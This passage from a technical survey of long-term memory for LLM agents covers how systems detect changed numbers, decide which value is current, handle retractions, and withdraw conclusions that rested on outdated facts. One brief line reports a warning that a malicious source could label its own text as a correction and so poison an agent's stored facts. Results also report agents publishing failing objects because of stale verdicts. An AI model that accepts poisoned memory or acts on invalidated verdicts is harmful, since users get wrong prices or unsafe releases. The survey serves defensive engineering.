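Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning caught the most wrong numbers but rejected more than half of the truthful ranges. A developer who measured only how many errors a model catches would therefore choose the model that most often rejects correct values. GPT-5 and o3 handled roundings and ranges about as well as the original claims, which suggests that they interpreted the approximations correctly. They still rejected roughly a quarter of true claims, whether original, rounded or given as ranges.

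The models missed small changes in notation more often than random numbers. When Aarnes and Setty changed percentages such as 4% to −4%, GPT-5 rejected only 33.3% of the claims and o3 rejected 25.5%. When they replaced the digits with "#" signs, GPT-5 rejected 19.7%. Software that requires a number and compares its sign would catch both changes.

Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt made the models more likely to reject both altered and true claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning caught 88.2% of the false minus signs, up from 58.8%, but accepted 63.1% of the unaltered true claims, down from 71.5%.

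These models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. The task was also harder than comparing two short records, because the evidence was long and each claim contained more than a number. Even so, it makes sense to use a model for the parts that require reading, such as working out whether a price includes tax, and to do the subtraction in software.

### Number checks in existing systems

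*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) checks for contradictions within a conversation using a rule close to a plain test for inequality. Like Yadav's MemStrata, it uses a language model to split each statement into a subject, a relation and an object. Software then compares new statements with earlier ones about the same subject. If the relations have an embedding similarity above 0.70 and the numbers in the objects differ, it reports a contradiction with a confidence of 0.92.

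The rule correctly reports a contradiction when "I own 3 dogs" is followed by "I own 1 dog". But it has no conversion or rounding step, so it would also report a contradiction between $40 a month and $480 a year if the relations were similar enough. It would miss a change from $40 to €40 because the numbers are equal.

Before comparing statements, SKG-Eval looks for words such as "change", "replace" and "instead" in the user's request, and sets aside the statements that the user wants to revise. This separates updates from contradictions in conversation. A price tool's output doesn't include such words, so an agent has to use dates to tell an updated price from a contradictory one.

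On a test of numerical contradictions, SKG-Eval scored an F1 of 71 out of 100, compared with 49 without the number rule and 47 for GPT-4o reading the whole conversation. F1 combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of contradictions found. The gain is large, but Shil and Samui designed the six test conversations for their own rules, and only one targeted numbers. They also found that most failures came from extracting the statements badly. Yadav, and Zhou and colleagues, found the same problem with fact keys.

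MOSAIC, the memory system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), checks each new fact before saving it. It retrieves the stored facts with the most similar embeddings and uses a language model to decide whether the new fact contradicts any of them. If so, MOSAIC can update the old fact, reject the new one or refer both to a person.

Zhao and colleagues put 50 errors into medical guidelines on high blood pressure and tested whether memory systems detected them. Fourteen were numerical, such as changing a target of below 130/80 to below 160/100. The rest were contradictory statements or inconsistent rules. One system, MOSAIC, detected 9 of the 14 numerical errors and 33 of the 50 overall. None of the six other systems detected more than one numerical error, and four detected none.

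The comparison favors MOSAIC in two ways. MOSAIC ran on Qwen3.5-plus while the other systems ran on GPT-4o, so part of the gap may come from the model. Most of the other systems also lacked a step for checking new facts against old ones. The test therefore gives some evidence that such a step helps, but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from MOSAIC's design.

Zhao and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. A system that flagged every new fact as a contradiction would have scored 50 out of 50, so developers need more than the detection rate to decide whether to use the check.

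The model often missed wrong values that were plausible. Zhao and colleagues attribute about 40% of the misses to this, but only 5 of the 17 misses in their results (29%) are numerical errors. The weakness is serious for stale memory because an outdated price was once correct, so it is nearly always plausible. Software can detect the difference between $40 and $50 by subtraction, even when both prices are plausible.

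Shi and colleagues use two models. A small model gives each pair of notes one score for topic and another for logical compatibility, which avoids relying on a single similarity score that barely changes when a number does. A larger model then decides how the notes are related, but only for pairs that share a topic and look incompatible. For numbers under a known key, the interval rule could replace the small model with very little computation.

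### When the two numbers never meet

Two values can be compared only if they are in the same place. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (November 2026) tested what happens when several agents share the reading. They planted 73 numerical conflicts across 11 tasks in which agents review a company's documents and report warning signs. For each conflict, they changed a recurring figure in some folders but not in others. The agents received the ordinary task instructions, with no hint about the conflicts.

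GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under three arrangements. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could choose to hand documents to workers. In the third, the lead agent had to hand them over and couldn't read them itself. Spending was about the same in each case.

| Arrangement | Agents read both values | Both values reached the agent in charge | Report flagged the conflict |
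|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Workers optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Workers required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Required workers found more of the conflicting pairs, but left many of them out when they summarised their findings. They reported both values for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read between them. When one worker read both values, the reports flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When the values went to different workers, each saw one ordinary-looking figure and had no reason to mention it, and the rate fell to 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for a single agent.

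Summaries explain only part of the problem. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna read both values in 69.9% of cases but flagged only 15.8%. It may have failed to detect the difference, or detected it but prioritized other material for the report.

The study compares documents with each other, not stored memories with tool results, so its percentages don't predict how often an agent would miss a price change. An agent that calls a price tool for a known plan has a much easier task than one looking for unspecified conflicts across folders of documents. But the same loss could occur if one agent keeps the notes and another calls the tools. To avoid it, each agent can write its values, with their fact keys and sources, to a shared table, and software can compare the values before anyone writes a summary.

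### How many alerts are right

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alerts if few values have changed. Suppose the system compares 1,000 stored values with fresh ones, and 50 have changed. The check detects 90% of real changes and wrongly flags 5% of unchanged values. On average, it raises 45 correct alerts (90% of 50) and 47.5 false ones (5% of 950), so only about 49% of its alerts are correct.

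The share of alerts that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of values that have changed, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 changes, 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 50 | 47.5 | 51% |
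| False alarms fall to 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 260 of the 1,000 values have changed | 234 | 37 | 86% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than perfecting detection, which makes little difference. The last row uses the earlier figure of 26% for a nine-day-old price. The check is much more reliable on old notes about prices than on recent notes about things that rarely change.

The calculation also shows why a missing false-alarm rate matters. If a model performed as GPT-5 did in Aarnes and Setty's tests, it would detect about 45 of the 50 changes but also flag about 227 unchanged values, and only 16% of its alerts would be right. Comparing two short prices is easier than judging the claims in those tests, so the actual false-alarm rate should be lower. A developer can measure it by running the check on pairs known to match, including pairs where one value is a yearly total, includes tax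 or is rounded.

Some false alerts do more harm than others. If the system replaces "$40 a month" with "$480 a year" for the same monthly plan, it loses nothing, but if it replaces a list price with a sale price, it discards a fact that is still true (a false drop). When testing the procedure, it therefore makes sense to look first for errors in scope, such as confusing these two prices.

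## Deciding which value is current and retiring the other

Once a system has found that the $40 from 3 March and the $50 from 20 June conflict, it has to decide which price to use in the next answer and what to do with the other. Usually it chooses the newer one. But an old value can arrive last, for example when an agent reopens an old email. A system that always uses whichever value arrived last will then replace a correct price with an outdated one.

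### Four ways to settle a conflict

| Choice | What the store holds afterwards | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the old value | $50 | Nobody will ask about the past | The system can't undo a mistake or explain a March invoice |
| Close the old value's interval | $50 as current, $40 as history | Most changes to prices and versions | Search may still return the $40 |
| Hold both as contested | $40 and $50, each with its source | Two sources disagree about the same date | The agent has no single answer until more evidence arrives |
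| Reject the new value | $40 as current, $50 in a log | The new value comes from an old copy or a weak source | The system may ignore a real change |

The system closes an interval by giving the old value an end date, so $40 becomes the price that applied until June. Murshed compared this method with overwriting on StaleBench's 468 test facts. When the system matched facts using a table of names and aliases, both methods ranked the current version first 97.2% of the time. Keeping the history meant storing 995 statements instead of 467.

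When the system matched facts by embedding similarity, the less reliable method, keeping the history did slightly worse, at 82.1% compared with 85.9%. If the system matches a new statement to the wrong fact, it marks a correct statement as outdated and ranks it below the statement that replaced it. Keeping the history is still worth the extra storage for most agents, because a developer can reverse that mistake.

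### MemStrata's rule on the price example

Yadav's MemStrata closes the old interval. On 20 June it would process the new price as follows.

1. The agent saves "Plan P costs $50 a month." The software compares the sentence with those already in the store and would drop it if it were an exact repeat.
2. A language model extracts the subject "plan P", the relation "monthly price" and the object "$50".
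3. The software puts the subject and relation into a standard form and looks for an active record with the same pair. It finds the March record, whose object is $40.
4. Because the objects differ, the software sets an end date on the March record and links it to its successor.
5. It saves the $50 record as active, with no end date.
6. When someone next asks about the price, the search covers only active records. The model receives the original sentence, because Yadav found that the extracted triple alone led to worse answers.

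If the new object had also been $40, the software would have treated the sentence as further support for the March record. If no record had matched the subject and relation, it would have saved a new fact. The third, fourth and fifth steps use no similarity score and no language model, so the same records always lead to the same decision.

The rule depends on the second step producing a clean triple. When it doesn't, MemStrata falls back on a similarity score and a language model, and it keeps everything except exact duplicates as separate facts. It might therefore never retire an old price if the new one appears in the middle of a long paragraph. The rule also needs the comparison procedure described earlier, because a plain text comparison would treat "$50" and "$50.00" as different values.

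After the update, the store might look like this.

| Record | Value | Valid from | Valid to | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 3 March | 20 June | Record 2 |
| 2 | $50 | 20 June | No end date | None |

These dates show when the agent saw each price, so they give the wrong answer to a question about 10 June, when the price was already $50. If the tool result includes the date of the increase, the system should use 1 June as the boundary. Otherwise, it should mark the days between the two lookups as uncertain.

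### When the newest observation should lose

MemStrata's rule treats the last value to arrive as the current one. That assumption fails in at least three common situations.

The first is a cached tool result. Suppose the agent calls a second price service on 21 June and gets a cached response of $40, which the vendor's server generated on 30 May. The result is new to the agent, but it describes the price before the increase. The system should compare when the source produced each value (30 May for $40, 20 June for $50) and keep the $50.

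The more recent value can come from a less authoritative source. If a reseller's blog gives the price as $45 on 22 June, the agent should still use the price from the vendor's own tool, because the vendor decides what the customer pays. The ranking of sources has to depend on the attribute, because the price tool is the best source for the list price but may have no record of a discount that one customer negotiated.

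An agent may also reread an old file. On 25 June it opens a price list from March and finds $40. The reading is recent, but the information is more than three months old.

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "static conflict" for a later false statement that should not overwrite a stable fact. Tao and colleagues compared ten earlier tests of long-term memory and found that nine covered only conflicts in which a newer true value replaces an older one, while the tenth covered no conflicts. A system that always chose the latest value could do well on those nine and still mishandle a cached price or an old price list. They also tested six memory systems on several kinds of conflict and found that the systems' strengths varied with the kind.

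#### Timestamps and arrival order

A system can judge which value is newer by timestamp or order of arrival. Murshed shuffled the timestamps, the order of arrival, or both to test what happens when either signal is wrong. The table shows how often the current version ranked first. Both overwriting methods match facts by exact name.

| Method | Correct data | Shuffled timestamps | Shuffled arrival order | Both shuffled |
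|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Similarity search, then newest timestamp first | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% | 44.9% |
| Overwrite with the latest arrival | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Overwrite only if the timestamp is newer | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 45.0% |

Each method depends on one signal and does no better than plain similarity search when that signal is wrong. Keeping the old value and recording when it stopped being valid gave the same results as overwriting it with whichever value arrived last, so keeping history doesn't help the system choose the right value.

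Murshed also ran a milder test than shuffling everything, in which an outdated report arrived late for some of the facts. The score for overwriting with the latest arrival fell from 97.2% to 87.5% when 10% of facts had late reports, to 72.9% at 25%, and to 48.6% at 50%. Overwriting only when the report had a newer timestamp scored 97.2% at every level.

Late reports are hard to notice because the model receives one outdated value and nothing to contradict it. When Murshed gave two models only an outdated statement, without a date, neither answered any questions correctly.

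For most agents, comparing timestamps is therefore safer than relying on arrival order, as long as each timestamp shows when the source produced the value. If the agent stamps the $40 from the March price list with the date it reopened the file, it will wrongly choose $40 under either method.

### Telling a re-read from a real revert

Sometimes an old value comes back because it is true again. A vendor may withdraw a price increase, or a developer may return to an earlier package version after a bad release. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav proves that a system can't distinguish such a revert from a re-read if it has only the values and the order in which they arrived.

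Call the $40 price A and the $50 price B, and consider two histories.

- **Re-read:** The vendor raises the price from A to B. The agent then reopens the March price list and sees A. The current price is B.
- **Revert:** The vendor raises the price from A to B and then withdraws the increase. The agent looks up the price and sees A. The current price is A.

In both cases the system receives A, B, A. A deterministic rule must return the same price in both, so it is wrong in one. A system that instead picks A at random with probability p is right with probability p after a revert and 1 − p after a re-read, so it can't be right more than half the time in both. A more capable model would face the same limit, because the information it needs isn't in the input.

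#### The test on 130 software changes

Yadav measured how much damage re-reads can do, using 130 bug fixes that each changed one value in a software project. In the ordinary test, the memory received all 130 old statements and then all 130 new ones. The re-read test added a third step, repeating the 130 old statements word for word although the new values were still correct.

| Method | Correct, ordinary test | Outdated, ordinary test | Correct, after re-reads | Outdated, after re-reads |
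|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 61.5% | 36.1% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Search results sorted by most recent arrival | 50.8% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 73.9% |
| MemStrata | 98.5% | 0% | 10.8% | 88.5% |
| MemStrata with a guard | Not reported | Not reported | 97.7% | 0.8% |

The re-reads reduced MemStrata's correct answers from 128 to 14. Plain similarity search did much better because it still had both values, while MemStrata had retired the correct one. Sorting by arrival produced few outdated answers in the ordinary test mainly because the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions.

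Before making a value active, the guard checks whether the system has already retired that value for the same fact. If it has, the guard keeps the current value. This restored accuracy to 127 correct answers.

After a real revert, the guard keeps the wrong value. Yadav didn't measure this failure, but it follows from the rule. If all 130 values had really reverted, the guard would have blocked every correct update.

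Let q be the share of returning values that are real reverts. Ignoring other errors, MemStrata handles a share 1 − q of these cases correctly with the guard and a share q without it. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the guard helps only when fewer than half of the returning values are real reverts. That is likely for an agent that reads folders of old documents. For live price lookups, the opposite is more likely, because prices often return to an earlier level after a promotion. The guard would reject the restored price no matter how many times the tool returned it.

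The test has other limits. Yadav wrote the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases. The test deliberately re-read every old value, so the results don't show how often agents re-read old values in practice. The model that judged the answers came from the same family as the model that wrote them.

#### Using the source to decide

Yadav recommends recording whether an input is only an observation of a value or evidence that the value changed. Suppose the store holds $50 as the current price and the agent receives $40 on 25 June.

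| Where the $40 came from | What it shows | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| A live call to the vendor's price tool | The price today | Make $40 current again |
| A vendor notice withdrawing the increase from 24 June | A change and its date | Make $40 current from 24 June |
| A price list from March | The price in March | Keep $50 and log the reading |
| An undated web page | A price at an unknown time | Call the price tool, or hold both values as contested |

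The software that fetched the value should label it with its source type. If the system relied on the retrieved text for this label, it could accept a price from any web page that described the price as a correction. Yadav warns that a malicious source could exploit this.

### Retractions and contested reports

A correction may also show that a value was wrong without giving the right one. Suppose the vendor announces on 27 June that the $50 listing was an error but doesn't repeat the old price. To restore $40, the system needs a record of which value the $50 replaced.

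*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a memory that keeps these links. For each new fact, a language model chooses one of six operations, and ordinary software applies it.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Accept | The new value becomes current, and the system marks the old one as superseded |
| Reject | The new value becomes current, and the system marks the old one as wrong |
| Revoke | The system withdraws the current value and restores the one it replaced, if there is one |
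| Contest | The old value stays current for now, with the new one saved as an alternative |
| Resolve | One contested value becomes current, and the system marks the others as wrong |
| No change | The new observation counts as support for the current value |

In the terms used earlier, "accept" is an update and "reject" is a revision.

Qin and Lu tested retractions on 140 cases about household objects. In each case, the memory received an object's location, then a false report that the object had moved. A later message withdrew the report without repeating the original location. The table shows how often each system recovered the original location, counting only cases where it had accepted the false report.

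| Memory | Retraction immediately after the error | After 32 unrelated events |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Lu's system | 100% | 100% |
| The same system without history | 0% | 0% |
| Search over the original statements | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Graphiti | 0% | 0% |

The system without history was bound to fail, because the original location appeared nowhere else. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, had kept the original location and marked it invalid, but it failed because it had no operation for making an invalid fact valid again. Its result after 32 events is based on only 16 cases, since it rarely accepted the false report in that test. Mem0, another memory system, accepted the false report in only 12 of the 140 cases.

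In a second test, two reports gave different locations for an object, with no reason to prefer either, until a later check established the correct one. Qin and Lu's system flagged every conflict and gave the right location after the check in 97.9% of cases. A model that searched the original statements instead noticed 96.4% of the conflicts but gave the right location after the check in only 57.1% of cases. Graphiti kept both reports valid in 10.7% of cases and gave the right location after the check in 39.3%.

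These tests used simple, explicit sentences, and the system did much worse on ordinary conversation. On the 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that users had changed, answers from its stored values were correct 52.6% of the time and outdated 33.3% of the time. Searching the original messages gave 69.2% correct and 23.6% outdated answers. In one conversation, a passing remark about owning a home changed the answer to the test question from $350,000 to $400,000, but the model that extracted the facts saved neither figure. A larger extraction model raised the system's accuracy to 61.5%.

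Qin and Lu's system doesn't weigh the authority of sources, so a price from a reseller's blog could replace the vendor's own. They also point out that marking a value as superseded doesn't erase it. If a user asks a company to delete personal data, the system has to remove the value, its embedding and anything derived from it.

### What deployed systems do

Murshed tested three available memory systems and one published method on 150 facts that had changed. The table below covers statements with full names. The last column shows how often Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly from the top five results.

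| System | Current value in the first result | Both values in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% |
| Graphiti 0.29.2, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti 0.29.2, valid facts first | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% |
| LangMem 0.0.30 with Qwen2.5 14B | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% |
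| LangMem 0.0.30 with GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% |
| ERASE with Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% |

The Mem0 and Graphiti rows used Qwen2.5 14B to process the statements.

In **Mem0** version 0.1.118, a language model compares each new statement with similar memories and decides whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. In version 2.0.11, the same function only adds memories. It turned 329 statements into 857 memories without updating any, so the old values stayed in the store.

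With Qwen2.5, the older version of Mem0 often labelled a memory as updated but left the old text in place. Going by its labels, it ranked the current value first 91.3% of the time, but when Murshed checked the text, the figure was 57.3%. With GLM-4.6, it extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements, because its default instructions are to extract facts about the user. A developer who wants to store prices or package versions would need to change those instructions, which Mem0 allows.

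Graphiti detects most changes, but its default search doesn't use this information. It marked 157 facts as invalid, compared with 179 replacements in the data. The default search returned invalid facts alongside valid ones, and for 96 of the 150 questions it ranked an invalid fact above a valid one. Graphiti has a validity filter, but the developer has to turn it on. When Murshed moved the valid facts to the top, the current value ranked first 83.3% of the time, up from 34.7%, without more language model calls.

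LangMem rewrites existing memories, and the outcome depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5 mostly replaced old values with new ones. GLM-4.6 combined them into short biographies, such as a list of every team a motorcycle racer had ridden for, so the first result usually contained both current and outdated values. About a quarter of these biographies mentioned years after 2020, when the test data ended, so the model had added information from its training. Some of that information was true, but once it is mixed with tool results, it is no longer possible to tell reliably where each fact in the store came from.

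**ERASE** is a published method that Murshed reimplemented. For each new statement, a model reviews the five most similar stored facts and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6, it produced the best results of the four. With Qwen2.5, it sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and no version of 13.3% of the facts appeared in the search results. ERASE also depends on finding the old fact. When later statements used shortened names, the share of current values ranked first fell from 95.3% to 71.3% with GLM-4.6.

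These results come from 150 facts and one answering model, and they apply only to the versions tested. Mem0's change didn't alter its documented interface, so a developer could install the new release without noticing that updates had stopped. A quick test is to save "Plan P costs $40 a month", then "Plan P costs $50 a month", and search for the price. The test should also include several other facts, because Graphiti put the current value first when Murshed stored two statements but not when he stored six.

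### Leaving the choice to the model

If a developer skips these rules, keeps every statement, and lets the model work out which value is current when it answers, accuracy can fall as the value changes more often. Qin and Lu tested this with objects that had moved one or more times. The model received the ten most similar statements, in order of similarity. Its accuracy was 100% after one move, 72.9% after two, 42.9% after four and 25.0% after eight. Their own system, which applied each move as it arrived, was right every time.

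The main difficulty was the order of the moves. When the model received only the relevant moves, in the order they happened, it still answered 94.3% of questions correctly after eight moves. Numbering the statements but leaving them mixed with others gave 64.3% accuracy. Using a model with 35 billion parameters instead of 4 billion raised the original accuracy only from 25.0% to 33.6%.

#### Tool results against training

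The model may also have its own idea of the answer from training. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once using only what they had learned in training and once using only tools. The two answers differed for between 14.1% and 83.2% of questions, depending on the model. (The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but its figures for the seven models average 39.9%.)

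When the answers differed, the researchers asked the model to choose. They report how often each model chose wrongly when only the tool answer was right, and how often it did so when only the trained answer was right. Combining these rates with the number of cases of each kind shows how the model's choices compare with always trusting the tool. The last two columns cover only questions for which exactly one of the two answers was right.

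| Model | Answers differed | Only the tool answer was right | Only the trained answer was right | Model chose correctly | Correct if it always trusted the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 58% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 59% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 59% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 64% | 42% |

Three of the four models would have done better if they had always used the tool's answer. Qwen 2.5 would have done worse, because its tool answers were wrong more often than its answers from training. A tool answer can be wrong even when the tool is reliable, because the model chose the wrong tool or misread the result.

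Warning GPT-4o about possible misinformation reduced its conflict rate only slightly, from 14.1% to 13.8%, while giving it additional retrieved information reduced the rate to 11.5%.

The models are old, and most of the questions came from mathematics and general knowledge exams, where the right answer doesn't change. There is more reason to trust the tool on current prices and versions, which may have changed since the model's training ended. A developer can therefore have software check the new tool result for parsing errors and then choose it, instead of asking the model to decide.

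#### Notes that contradict what the agent can see

An agent may have direct evidence that a note is wrong and still act on it. *When Memory Lies* (2026) describes an experiment that separates failing to recognise an outdated note from acting on one. An agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid of frozen cells and holes, using written notes about where they are. The experimenters change some cells before or during the journey, so a note may describe a cell as frozen when it is now a hole.

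The model first checks its notes against a text description or an image of the current grid. It then crosses the grid with all its notes, a filtered set, or none. Because each note can be tied to a particular outcome, the researchers can trace a fall into a hole to the note that caused it. Comparing runs that use all the notes with runs that use none shows whether outdated notes are worse than no notes.

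In this setting, a fixed rule is easy to write. If the agent can currently see a cell, the observation should override the note. The same applies to a configuration file that a coding agent has just read, as long as the program uses that file.

### Conflicts with no single answer

Some conflicts can't be settled with the available evidence. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built 541 test cases of this kind. In 193 of them, the right answer depends on a context that the question doesn't mention. In another 121, a person's behavior keeps changing, and in the remaining 227, sources disagree and it isn't clear which one has authority.

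In one case involving an insurance claim for damaged equipment, a written policy sets out how to file the claim, but someone has verbally allowed an exception. The agent can't tell whether that person had the authority to allow it. A sensible response is to tell the user to preserve the evidence and get the exception confirmed in writing.

Yang and colleagues tested five models and found that they recognised conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their advice or asked a useful question. Fixed rules, such as always choosing one value or always giving a standard cautious reply, also did poorly. The researchers propose a policy in which the model first identifies what is unresolved, then chooses whether to commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask for information, postpone the decision, or suggest a trial the user can reverse.

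Suppose the price tool returns $50, but the vendor's account manager has promised this customer $40 by email. If the customer wants a rough budget, the agent can give both prices and explain what each depends on. If the customer is about to order, the agent should ask the vendor to confirm the discount first.

To do that, the agent needs to know where each price came from. When Yang and colleagues had memory systems extract facts from conversations, the systems often kept the topic but lost the context, date or source that explained the disagreement. If the store had reduced the email to "Plan P costs $40", the promised discount would look like an outdated list price, and an agent following a rule to favor the price tool would retire it.

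## Withdrawing conclusions that rested on the old value

Replacing an old price corrects one note, but the agent may have used that price to derive other notes. A saved budget total, a note naming the cheapest supplier, or a record that a package passed a security check can become wrong when a fact it depends on changes.

### One price and the notes that depend on it

Suppose a team has ten seats on a plan that costs $40 per seat per month. In March the agent saves an annual total of 10 × $40 × 12 = $4,800. In June the price tool returns $48, and the system correctly supersedes the stored $40 price. The plan now costs 10 × $48 × 12 = $5,760 a year, but the store still holds $4,800 under another key, "team's annual cost". No tool has returned a new value for that key, so the system has nothing to compare with the old total.

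| Saved note | What it rests on | After the price rises to $48 |
|---|---|---|
| The team has ten seats | The vendor's account page | Still true |
| The plan costs $4,800 a year | The price and the number of seats | The total is $5,760 |
| The plan fits the $5,000 budget | The annual total | False, by $760 |
| This is the cheapest supplier | The price and two competitors' prices | Unknown until the agent compares them again |

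The budget note is two steps away from the price and mentions neither the price nor the seats.

Software can recalculate the annual total if the store holds the formula and its inputs. It can't update the "cheapest supplier" note this way, because the competitors may have changed their prices too. It should withdraw that note rather than mark it false, since the plan may still be the cheapest at $48. Withdrawing the note means not presenting it as established until the agent has checked it again.

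*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations. In some of its conversations, the user gives a rule for the new value, such as which medication to take if a health condition changes. In others, the user mentions that one fact depends on another but gives no rule, so the right answer after a change is that the fact is now uncertain. Six memory systems running on gpt-4.1-mini averaged 3% when there was a rule and 1% when there wasn't. Most had stored both the dependency and the change but either failed to retrieve the change or didn't use it.

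The best result came from Claude Opus 4.7 keeping its notes in a single text file. It scored 32% with a rule and 59% without one, on a subset of 20 conversations. Opus wrote down what each fact depended on, and when a fact changed, it looked for the facts that depended on it and rewrote them. This cost about 70 times as much as the same file kept by gpt-4.1-mini, and the share of facts the system could repeat word for word fell from 95% to 60%.

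### Truth maintenance systems

Programs that record the reasons for their conclusions are much older than language models. *PACMI* traces the idea to Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, which stored a justification for each belief. When a justification lost its support, the program relabelled the beliefs that depended on it. De Kleer's 1986 version labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it held, so a program could work with several sets at once. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds Adapton, a related system from 2014 that marks results as "dirty" when an input changes and updates them when someone next asks for them.

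Those programs received the links between facts in a form software could follow. For an agent, such links are usually implicit in conversation, and memory products tend not to extract them. For example, Zep, a product built on Graphiti, can mark a project's deadline as outdated, but *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) points out that Zep doesn't then re-evaluate the meetings and team assignments planned around that deadline.

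### How Tether follows the links

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that publish software packages, datasets and similar objects. Its system, Tether, stores the results of verification checks so that the agent doesn't have to repeat them.

In one test history, a user shares a build record showing that the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which relies on the signing key onyx v4. The agent checks all three, and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security advisory that revokes onyx v4. The advisory names only the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The store still holds a record that grouse v2 passed, which was true when the agent saved it.

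Tether handles this as follows.

1. After the first session, a language model writes a record for each check. It contains the exact version and the verdict, which can be "passed", "failed" or "not established".
2. In the same record, the model lists the versions that the verdict rests on. The grouse record lists aspen v3, and the aspen record lists onyx v4.
3. After the advisory, the model changes the verdict for onyx. It doesn't need to find grouse or aspen.
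4. When the user asks to publish grouse, ordinary software follows the links from grouse to aspen to onyx. It searches the whole store, including records that the request didn't retrieve.
5. Because onyx has failed, the software shows the agent the grouse verdict as "not established". The stored record stays as it was.
6. The agent checks grouse again, learns that it no longer passes, and holds it back.

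The method works because the agent links each conclusion to its reasons when it reaches the conclusion, while those reasons are usually still in the context. If one of the reasons no longer holds weeks later, the conclusion may not be in the context, but the agent can find it by following the links. This takes less than a millisecond and needs no language model.

Tether also withdraws a verdict when the store contains a mention of a newer version of anything the verdict depends on. If aspen v4 appeared there, Tether would withdraw the grouse verdict even though grouse still used aspen v3. This is cautious, but rechecking grouse doesn't clear the warning, so the agent may have to do it again at every later request.

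The same design would also work for the annual total. Its record would list the March price and the seat count, and when the system superseded the price, the $4,800 total would appear as unsettled. Wang and colleagues tested only verification verdicts, though, so their results may not carry over to calculations.

### What the FALLOUT tests found

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of simulated work histories. The main test set has 60 histories of 24 to 33 sessions each, covering software, research and manufacturing. In each history, some objects fail at least five sessions after the agent verified the things that depend on them. A user may pass on a notice that names only the failed object, or the agent may discover the failure through its own check.

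Every memory system received the same recorded conversations. An agent running on GPT-6 Luna then had to publish or hold back 2,903 objects across 720 requests. It was told to reuse what its memory established, and it could also call a verification tool that always gave the right verdict but never the reason.

The table shows how often the agent published an object that should have failed because of something it depended on.

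| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 4.05 |
| Plain facts, without links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether used 37% fewer checks than checking everything. The plain-fact memory was the same system without the links, so the links account for almost all of the difference between 61.9% and 0.3%. Tether's links also directed the agent's checks to the right objects, with more than 0.9 checks per object where something upstream had failed and 0.15 where no failure was involved. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects whether or not anything had changed.

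With plain facts, the agent made more errors on objects further from the failure, publishing 55% of failing objects one link away and 71% of those three or more links away. Among unchecked objects with an outdated "passed" record, it published 645 of 657 when its context contained nothing about the failure. A more capable model would also have needed a check to avoid these errors, because its context would have looked the same if nothing had failed. When the context did mention the failed object, the agent still published 199 of 318. It also published 25% of failing objects when the model could see the whole store both while writing records and while answering.

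Links don't help when the requested object itself has failed. The agent published in 2.2% of those cases with Tether and 1.2% with plain facts. In all of these Tether errors, the user had mentioned the notice in passing while asking for something else, and the model recorded it without changing the old verdict.

Compared with checking everything, Tether made about 1.5 fewer checks per request but used about 8,200 more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). It therefore saves resources overall only if a check uses more than it takes to process about 5,400 tokens. A laboratory test would easily exceed that, but a single price lookup might not.

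### When links are missing

Tether depends on a language model to record the links, which is harder when the user explains a dependency in one session and the agent verifies the object in another. Wang and colleagues tested this case on 20 more histories.

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing objects published |
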